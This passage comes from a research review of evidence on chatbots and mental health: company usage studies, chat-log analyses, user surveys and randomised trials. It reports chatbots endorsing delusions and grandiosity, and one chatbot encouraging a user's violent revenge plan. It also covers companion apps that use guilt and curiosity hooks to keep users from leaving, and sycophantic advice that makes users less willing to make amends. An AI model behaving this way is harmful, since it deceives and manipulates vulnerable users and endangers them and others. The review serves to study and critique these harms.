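The Vanderbilt figure is about one-fifth of OpenAI's 0.07 percent, even though it covers people already receiving mental health care and OpenAI's covers everyone who used ChatGPT. If both measured the same problem equally well, the Vanderbilt figure should be far higher.

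The Vanderbilt search also covered a longer period than OpenAI's estimate, more than three years compared with one week. An estimate covering three years would have included a larger share of OpenAI's users, because different people fall ill in different weeks.

The two sources differ even more in how they detect cases. The researchers counted a Vanderbilt patient only if a clinician learned about the patient's chatbot use and recorded it, diagnosed a psychotic disorder, and described something they later judged to be worsening. OpenAI counted any ChatGPT user who typed something its methods treated as a possible sign of psychosis or mania.

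The 0.01 percent of messages is closer to Vanderbilt's 0.013 percent, but a share of patients can't be inferred from a share of messages. The Danish share includes eating disorders, yet it almost exactly matches OpenAI's 0.07 percent. With this many percentages to compare, some were likely to match by chance.

Neither the Vanderbilt figure nor the OpenAI figure measures harm that chatbots caused. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. If ChatGPT persuades one manic user to call his doctor and tells another that he is a prophet, the estimate counts both. It also includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT.

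The Vanderbilt researchers tried to judge whether the chatbot had made things worse, but clinicians' notes can't show how a patient would have fared without it. Both counts also leave out some people a chatbot may have harmed, such as someone who slowly stops seeing friends but never types anything alarming and never sees a psychiatrist.

### Anthropic's studies of Claude

*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), published by Claude's maker, Anthropic, started with about 4.5 million conversations. It used software to identify those in which people sought emotional or psychological support, including relationship advice. These made up 2.9 percent. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent.

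Claude refused or challenged something the user wanted in less than 10 percent of these supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. Users tended to sound slightly more positive at the end of a conversation than at the beginning. Anthropic took this shift as a sign that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative patterns, but it's weak evidence. As Anthropic acknowledges, people often open with their problem and then discuss it more calmly. A user whose grand theory Claude had just praised would also sound more positive, so this measure could miss one of the main harms at issue. Anthropic did not study delusions, extreme use or dependence in this work.

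A later study by Anthropic looked at conversations in which people ask for personal guidance about what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users, and found roughly 38,000 of this kind, or 6 percent. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in only 9 percent of these, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The last figure, which the low overall rate obscures, is worrying because spiritual themes are common in the delusions that people develop with chatbots.

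*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two outside institutions, is the study closest to the harms in the lawsuits. The researchers examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for any that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

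The Decoder's *Daddy, Master, Guru* reports that the potential to distort beliefs was rated severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Milder forms of the problem were much more common, appearing in 1 in 70 to 1 in 50 conversations.

Some of the severe cases closely resemble the published case reports. In one group of conversations, Claude used phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to present technical glitches and social media posts as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. In another group, it agreed that users were prophets or gods.

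But the severe category also includes conversations in which Claude made something up. Among moderate and severe cases combined, the possible distortion was most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. If Claude confidently tells someone that their ex-partner is a narcissist, that person may be badly misled without being psychotic. So 0.076 percent isn't an estimate of how often Claude reinforces delusions.

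The percentages are shares of conversations, and one heavy user could account for dozens of them. In the researchers' illustration, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, but that figure does not measure how many people would be involved. The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person calls moderate and the model calls severe still meets it. Severe cases are so rare that a few such mistakes could change their share considerably.

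Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what a user believed or did after a conversation, so they rated its potential to distort the user's beliefs or actions. In 0.048 percent of conversations, they found signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They regard this figure as a minimum, since people who act on a false belief may never return to tell Claude about it. But it could overstate what Claude caused, because Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with the user, and many of those users presumably held the belief already.

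In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Thumbs-up ratings were also one of the signals behind OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, so data from a second company now gives the pattern some support. The share of worrying conversations in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but a change in which users leave feedback could explain it.

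OpenAI and Anthropic collected these data from general-purpose chatbots. Anthropic warns that patterns may be very different on platforms built for companionship or roleplay. Usage data from those platforms would be the most useful to a regulator.

### Chat logs from people who report harm

Company studies cover huge numbers of conversations but reveal little about any one person. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead studied 19 people closely, using chat logs that contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some had answered a survey asking for volunteers whom chatbots might have harmed. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have hurt them emotionally. When the researchers could identify the model used in a conversation, it was usually GPT-4o.

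The researchers listed 28 things a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot is conscious, and had a Google model check every message for each of them. They found sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages, but they defined it broadly. Their definition includes restating what the user has said to signal understanding, which therapists also do and which appeared in 36 percent of the chatbots' messages. The more specific results are more troubling. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21 percent.

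Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. The model was wrong in nearly four in ten of its flags for violence, even among people selected because they had been in trouble. The share of false flags would probably be higher among ordinary users, since violent thoughts must be rarer among them. Moore and colleagues themselves recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about any proportion that comes from an AI model's labels.

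When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 17 percent of cases and encouraged it in a third. One user, who believed that OpenAI had killed his AI girlfriend, wrote that he wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

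These percentages describe a few dozen messages from a handful of people, so they can't show how often chatbots respond this way in general. All 19 people had delusions because the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of them. One of the 19 died by suicide. The logs show that these replies occurred repeatedly in real conversations with people in serious trouble, and they contain far more material than any of the published case reports.

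Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. A chatbot's affection might keep people talking, but people who are already deeply attached are also likely to talk about love and to stay longer. Correlations in the logs can't separate these explanations.

Some of the same researchers tried to find out who was influencing whom. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) also studied logs from 19 people, recruited in much the same way. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then built a statistical model to predict the next label from the earlier ones. In one version, delusional messages from the chatbot could affect what the user wrote later. In the other, the chatbot could echo the user but not influence them. The version with influence in both directions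 fitted the logs much better.

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's replies, but only briefly, while a delusional message from the chatbot had a weaker and somewhat longer-lasting effect on the user. On average, the strongest influence was the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages, which roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. If that is right, making a chatbot less ready to agree with its user would solve only part of the problem. It would also have to stop building on its own delusional statements, perhaps by starting afresh without the earlier conversation.

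This is better evidence about the human half of the feedback loop than Dohnány and colleagues could get from two copies of a model talking to each other, but it does not prove that the chatbots caused anything. Mehta and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Economists call this Granger causality, but a hidden common cause can also produce it. For example, if a user's illness is getting worse, the chatbot's replies may reflect that and so predict the next delusional message without influencing it.

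The labels may also exaggerate the link. The AI model that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made an ambiguous answer from the user look delusional too. When the model labelled a user's message as delusional, most of the human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time. The logs contain 390,447 messages but come from only 19 people, all of whom had already experienced delusions. Mehta and colleagues say the best test would be an experiment in which researchers controlled what the chatbot said, but that running one on delusions would be unethical.

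## Surveys and follow-up studies of users

Surveys of the general population can show how many people turn to chatbots for comfort or company, which chat logs from people with delusions can't. The results depend heavily on the question asked.

### How many people turn to chatbots for company

Four American surveys give the most useful counts. Two are from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers adults, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) covers teenagers. The other two are from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers children from the age of nine, and *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reports on a survey of companion use run a year earlier.

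| Survey | People questioned | Use in question | Share who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | "For emotional support or advice" | 10% |
| | | "For companionship" | 4% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | "Get emotional support or advice" | 12% |
| | | "Casual conversation" | 16% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 children aged 9–17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | About 32% (37% of those who use AI) |
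| Klein | 1,060 teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Any use of an AI companion | Nearly 75% |

The estimates range from 4 percent to nearly 75 percent mostly because the surveys asked different questions. Someone can discuss a problem with AI without getting emotional support from it, and many teenagers try companions just for entertainment. Common Sense Media defined AI companions clearly in its 2025 questionnaire, but its head of research, Michael Robb, told Klein that some teenagers might have confused them with models such as ChatGPT. Pew did not ask teenagers about "companionship", so the teenagers' 16 percent for casual conversation isn't comparable with the adults' 4 percent.

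About 11 million American adults, or 4 percent, used chatbots for company, though that includes both occasional and daily users. Among chatbot users, the share was 8 percent. This is far above the 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users who showed signs of heightened attachment in OpenAI's data, probably because most people who use a chatbot for company don't become strongly attached to it.

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support or companionship. Twenty percent got emotional support or advice from chatbots and 7 percent used them for companionship, compared with 2 and 1 percent of people aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Only 3 percent of all adults used Character.AI, so most of those who get emotional support from a chatbot probably get it from a general-purpose one, which a law limited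 to companion apps would not cover.

Surveys may also miss some of the people who matter most to this question. Pew reached teenagers through their parents, and 449 parents did not consent to contact with their teenager. The firm that ran Common Sense Media's 2026 survey also reached teenagers through their parents, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026). A teenager who hides a chatbot relationship from the family may also hide it from a pollster. Pew adjusts its samples to match the population on characteristics such as age, income and ethnicity, but not on loneliness. All four surveys are American, so they are only a rough guide to chatbot use in the European Union.

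### What counts as dependence

Using a chatbot for comfort differs from depending on it. Common Sense Media came closest to measuring dependence with a single question, which asked how hard it would be to go without AI for a month. Twenty percent of children who used AI said it would be very or somewhat hard, as did 42 percent of daily users. Some of them may have meant that they relied on AI for homework rather than for comfort. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a questionnaire called LLM-D12 distinguishes dependence on AI for tasks from emotional dependence.

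Dependence was the largest topic in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, accounting for 36 of its 119 articles. Across this research, people with more signs of problematic use tended to have more mental health symptoms. This finding depends heavily on what researchers count as a sign, and they often borrow their criteria from addiction research.

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, use six components of behavioural addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths set out in 2005. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience) and changes their mood. They need more of it over time to get the same effect (tolerance), and they feel distress when it stops (withdrawal). It conflicts with the rest of their life, and they return to it after trying to quit (relapse). A questionnaire built on this model has questions on each component.

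One Reddit user wrote about sending an AI companion a picture of a burrito, then blushing and being unable to concentrate at work. Agarwal and colleagues present this as an example of two signs of addiction, salience and mood modification, but these signs describe a new love affair as well as they describe gambling. The researchers also relabel tolerance as "attachment to chatbot", which blurs the difference between being fond of something and needing more and more of it. Withdrawal, conflict and relapse are better evidence that a habit is hard to stop or crowds out other things.

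When people use AI to make decisions, a fairly clear test of overreliance is whether they accepted a wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that emotional support has no equivalent test, so they looked for reliance that was compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy, and recorded harm separately. They studied 114 conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out those that consisted only of role-play. They found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2 percent of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5 percent (12 conversations).

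Such behaviour appeared in 63.2 percent of conversations but only 9.8 percent of users' messages. If each message independently had a 9.8 percent chance of containing it, a conversation with seven user messages would be more likely than not to include an instance. At least 60 of the 72 conversations with such behaviour showed no harm, although the transcripts don't record what happened to users outside the conversation.

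### Companionship and wellbeing on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats. Only 11.8 percent said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 percent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Asking people for their main reason may therefore miss much of the companionship.

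People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users. The regression coefficient was −0.48 (95 percent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25) after adjustment for intensity of use, length of use, age, gender and relationship status. For comparison, the coefficient for being single was −0.47. Two other measures of companionship, one taken from users' descriptions and one from their chats, were also negatively associated with wellbeing, with coefficients of −0.32 and −0.27.

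More intense use, by contrast, was associated with higher wellbeing (0.27). If that association holds, a regulator could not use time spent on an app as a simple measure of harm. But the intensity scale also included questions about emotional connection to chatbots, and the association disappeared in the analysis of donated chats.

Zhang and colleagues also found that using chatbots for companionship was more strongly associated with low wellbeing among people who used them more intensely or disclosed more to them. These results fit the idea that dependence causes the harm. However, they appeared only when the researchers grouped people by their stated main purpose for using chatbots, which put about 130 people in the companionship group.

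The wellbeing score makes the main result harder to interpret. It averages six items, three of which cover loneliness, social support and belonging. Someone who seeks out a companion because they have few friends will probably score low on these before sending any messages. In another model, which adjusted for the number of close friends and relatives but not for intensity of use, the coefficient was only −0.22. The two models also differ in other ways, so adjusting for friendships may not explain the whole drop, but the estimate clearly depends on what the researchers adjust for.

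The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. The study therefore leaves out minors and people who quit quickly, whether because they were bored or upset.

### What Reddit posts add

Agarwal and colleagues collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between people and AI companions. They sorted these into ten roles, most commonly friend (36 percent) and romantic partner (31 percent). Disruption to daily life appeared in 25 percent of interactions with a "coach", 19 percent with a "guardian" and 17 percent with a "friend". A "romantic partner" was more often associated with changes in mood (38 percent) and with dominating the user's thoughts and behaviour (29 percent).

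The result for coaches fits poorly with the researchers' suggestion that regulators set stricter requirements for high-risk roles such as romantic companions. But the data are too weak to show which role is most dangerous. About 62 percent of the posts came from a Replika forum that opened in 2017, so some predate today's language models. From the much larger Character.AI forum, the researchers took only posts with a popularity score above 25, which favours stories other users found striking.

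The language model also identified harm readily. It listed 10,852 harms and 11,245 benefits in the 8,207 interactions. It listed a harm in the cheerful burrito post because the companion had distracted its user at work. These totals can't show whether companions do more harm than good.

The choice of forum can shape the findings too. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, found that difficulty with self-regulation was the most common theme in posts from two Reddit communities, one of which is called ChatbotAddiction.

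### Reported benefits, and distress when a service closes

Many of the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' survey described emotional support, less loneliness and better moods. Some also described excessive use and withdrawal from other people. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users of companion apps credit the apps with easing suicidal thoughts. In a survey of students who used Replika, for example, some said it had halted such thoughts.

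If those students are right, the benefit could outweigh a lot of milder harm. But they can't know what they would have done without Replika, just as a bereaved family can't know whether the person they lost would have survived if they hadn't used a chatbot. A survey of users also can't include anyone who died. A regulator who takes the families' accounts seriously should do the same with the students' accounts, and treat both as incomplete.

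In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 72 percent of adult chatbot users said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships, while 13 percent said they helped and 15 percent said they hurt. Few of these people used chatbots for companionship, so the answers are weak evidence about those who did.

Americans are more pessimistic about other people's use. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Thirty-nine percent thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19 percent thought the opposite. These opinions, which news coverage of suicides may have influenced, don't measure the effects of using a chatbot.

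Losing a chatbot companion can itself cause distress. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. An addiction scale might count this as withdrawal, but people also grieve for relationships that were good for them, so the distress does not show that users' attachment had harmed them. A regulator that orders an abrupt shutdown could also hurt some of the people it is trying to protect.

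### Does loneliness come first?

Children who use AI more often are more likely to be lonely. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54 percent of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47 percent of weekly users, 44 percent of monthly users, and 33 percent of those who used AI less often or not at all. Common Sense Media acknowledges that loneliness could be a cause or a result of heavier use.

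A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a survey of 1,000 teenagers finds 200 companion users, half of them lonely, and 800 non-users, a quarter of them lonely. Two different histories could produce this result.

| | Loneliness leads to use | Use leads to loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Users who were lonely before they started | 100 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Users who are lonely at the time of the survey | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
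| Non-users who are lonely at the time of the survey | 200 of 800 | 200 of 800 |

In the first history, 300 teenagers are already lonely. Of these, 100 start using companions, as do 100 of the other 700, and nobody's loneliness changes. In the second, 200 teenagers start using companions for reasons unrelated to loneliness. Only 50 of them are lonely at the time, and the companions make another 50 lonely. Without companions, those other 50 would not have become lonely in the second history, but loneliness in the first would have been the same.

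Questioning the same teenagers before and after they start would separate these two histories. Researchers can do this with a pair of equations:

- Later loneliness = a + b × earlier loneliness + c × earlier use
- Later use = d + e × earlier use + f × earlier loneliness

If c is positive, users became lonelier than non-users who had started out equally lonely. If f is positive, lonely people went on to use companions more than others who had started with the same level of use. Both can be positive, as they would be if loneliness and use each increased the other.

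Even then, a positive c would not prove that companions cause loneliness. A teenager whose best friend moves away in March might download a companion in April and be lonelier by summer because the friend is gone. Researchers can compare each person's loneliness with that person's usual level, which removes the effect of lasting traits such as shyness, but not of events like this one. Randomly assigning people to use a companion or not would deal with this problem, because friends would be equally likely to move away in both groups.

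Surveys and follow-up studies can also make chatbots look better than they are. People often seek comfort when they feel worst and then recover on their own, so a study that starts when they download an app may overstate how much the app helped. Isolated people may also stop answering surveys, which would hide some of the worst outcomes. An annual survey could miss a crisis that developed over a few weeks.

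None of these surveys measured loneliness and chatbot use twice in the same people. Zhang and colleagues asked how long people had used Character.AI and found almost no association with wellbeing (a coefficient of 0.01). This is weak evidence against the idea that companion chatbots gradually harm users' wellbeing, because users who got worse may have stopped using Character.AI before the survey. Donated chat histories are often too short to show how users change over time. Nguyen and colleagues had usable dates for 63 people, and half of those histories covered no more than a few hours.

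Common Sense Media plans to survey new groups of children in later years, which will show how the age group changes but not what happens to any one child. Pew draws its adult samples from a standing panel, so it could ask the same people about loneliness and chatbot use twice, a few months apart.

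## Experiments on people

Random assignment solves the problem that the surveys could not. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot for a month, both groups should include roughly equal numbers of lonely people and people in the early stages of an illness. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

An experiment can isolate the effects only of what the researcher assigned. If participants choose how long to talk to a chatbot, the experiment is little better than a survey as evidence about the effects of long conversations. The result also depends on what the comparison group did, since people who talk to a chatbot can easily do better than people on a waiting list but worse than people who talk to a friend.

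### Relief from loneliness

The most encouraging results come from earlier work by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, described briefly in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). In one study, 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that companions in these experiments relieved loneliness temporarily, mainly because users felt heard. They relieved it more than YouTube, journaling or a task-focused assistant did, and about as much as a conversation with a human stranger.

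A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) was less favourable. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student every day for two weeks, to chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or to write a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9 percent (404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

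These findings are compatible, because a chatbot may improve someone's mood for an evening without changing how lonely they are two weeks later. Students who chatted with Sam reported less negative mood afterwards than those who kept a journal. The comparison with a human partner also slightly favoured the human, because the paired students had met briefly in person, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out. First-year students are surrounded by potential friends, so the results may not apply to an isolated 80-year-old who has nobody to text.

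*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a commercial chatbot, or playing word games, and analysed the 155 who finished. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. Replika users, however, reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

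With about 78 people in each group, this trial could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another.) Its results therefore suggest that a dramatic effect on the average user is unlikely, but a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

### A month with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a much larger trial using ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss anything they liked, personal matters (such as what they were most grateful for) or impersonal ones (such as how history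 shaped modern technology).

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it. Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The clearest randomised result is that a chatbot's design affects how long people use it. People assigned to use ChatGPT by text spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with it, compared with 5.56 minutes for those assigned the neutral voice. Those assigned the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes, about 40 percent more than the text group.

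The results for wellbeing are harder to read. The table gives regression coefficients, and positive numbers mean a worse outcome.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 | Yes, but adjusted for time spent |
| Engaging voice rather than text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 | Yes, but adjusted for time spent |
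| Personal rather than open-ended topics | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 | Yes, but adjusted for time spent |
| More time per day | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 | No |

Adjusting for time spent partly undoes the randomisation. The engaging voice led people to talk for longer, so someone who used it for six minutes a day was typical of that group, while someone who typed for six minutes was unusually keen. The adjustment therefore compares different kinds of people. The differences are also small. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so 0.04 points is about a twentieth of the ordinary variation between participants.

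The last row looks most like the harm alleged in the lawsuits, but the researchers didn't assign how long people talked. Those who chose to talk for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. Long conversations could have caused this, but people who were having a bad month could also have turned to ChatGPT more. Nobody used it very heavily by the standards of the case reports. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

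### Varying how warm the chatbot is

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the behavior that worries critics of companion chatbots. The researchers identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, which included joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing personal interest. By adding or subtracting measured amounts of this pattern, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to intensely friendly, to compare as a drug trial compares doses.

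For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss emotional or political matters, and gave some of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

People initially found the friendlier versions more engaging, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with the friendlier versions were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and afterwards they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. In a second study, 1,506 other people had just one session, and the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on their inclination to seek AI companionship a month later.

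None of this showed up in people's mental health. The friendlier versions changed emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) by 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04, also indistinguishable from zero. The intervals are narrow, so this is good evidence that a month of brief daily conversations with a warmer chatbot, rather than a colder one, neither noticeably harms nor helps the average adult.

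The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics, and scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the chatbot. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, personal topics reduced dependence. That trial compared personal topics with a free choice of topic, used different questions and adjusted for time, so the apparent contradiction may come from the methods.

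Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 percent of participants liked the chatbot less as the weeks passed but grew sadder about leaving it, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. An effect of this size could matter a great deal at the scale of ChatGPT. But the pattern comes from trends in a few ratings, and sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Feeling sadder about the end of a study is also much less serious than being unable to stop using a chatbot or losing friends.

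Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth (0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1), and the most intense version put people off. The researchers scored 100 leading models on the same scale and placed the median 2025 release at 0.28. An ordinary assistant may therefore be closer to the peak than an app that constantly declares its love, so a law that covers only products marketed as companions may leave out assistants that foster more attachment than some of the apps it covers.

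The trial also bears on Østergaard's idea that a chatbot's lifelike manner contributes to delusions. After a month with the friendlier versions, people's belief that AI systems are actually conscious was 4.9 points stronger. Most participants still did not believe it, and the belief is not a delusion. But the result shows that a chatbot's manner can change what ordinary users think they are talking to.

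### Making it harder to say goodbye

At the end of that trial, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. A goodbye also signals that the user is about to leave, so the chatbot can reply with a message urging them to stay.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, 37 percent of the replies used emotional pressure, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the companion by going. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and run by a public benefit corporation, never used emotional pressure, so a companion app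 can evidently let users leave without pressuring them. It is unclear from the audit whether the other companies designed these replies or their models picked them up in training.

The researchers then tested the tactics on people. They had 1,161 adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and send a goodbye, to which Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies. Participants could then leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. (The neutral reply was worded differently in the two experiments.)

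| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea not to leave, because the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
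| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The plea was written to make people feel guilty, but neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. The hint kept people by making them curious, while the other tactics often drew irritated replies. In a sample of people who sent at least one more message, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were being polite.

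De Freitas and colleagues describe the effect as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the most effective tactic added only about 80 seconds. A single delay of that length is trivial, though it might matter to someone who gets the same reply every night when they try to go to bed. The experiment can't show the effect of that repetition, or whether guilt works better on someone who has loved a companion chatbot for a year.

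Competition is unlikely to remove the teasing hint, the tactic that works best. It kept people chatting longest, yet made them no more likely to want to quit the app than a neutral reply did. Customers don't seem to mind it, though they may turn against an app that begs or threatens.

### Flattering advice

If flattery can strengthen a false belief, it should also be able to strengthen an ordinary one, which is much safer to test. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined being in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot about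 a real conflict from their own lives.

In the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In the imagined disputes, the effect on willingness to make amends was two to three times as large, and the effect on feeling in the right was one and a half to two times as large. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattering ones.

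This is the best experimental evidence so far for the human half of the feedback loop, in which a user takes the chatbot's agreement as confirmation. The effect persisted after the researchers adjusted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, which suggests that it isn't confined to vulnerable people. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, though, flattery did more to convince people that they were in the right if they viewed AI favourably. Feeling a little too justified after one conversation about a quarrel is also very different from coming to believe over several weeks that intelligence agencies are watching you, and no trial has tested whether the same process leads from one to the other.

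The experiments also had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences between the groups therefore combine the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. If people were already fairly sure they were right, much of the difference may have come from the critical chatbot changing their minds.

Participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were about 13 percent more willing to return to it, so a company that relies on user feedback will conclude that flattery improves its product. In one of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. This is evidence against the assumption behind the EU's transparency duty, that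 people can protect themselves once they know they are dealing with a machine.

### Chatbots built for therapy

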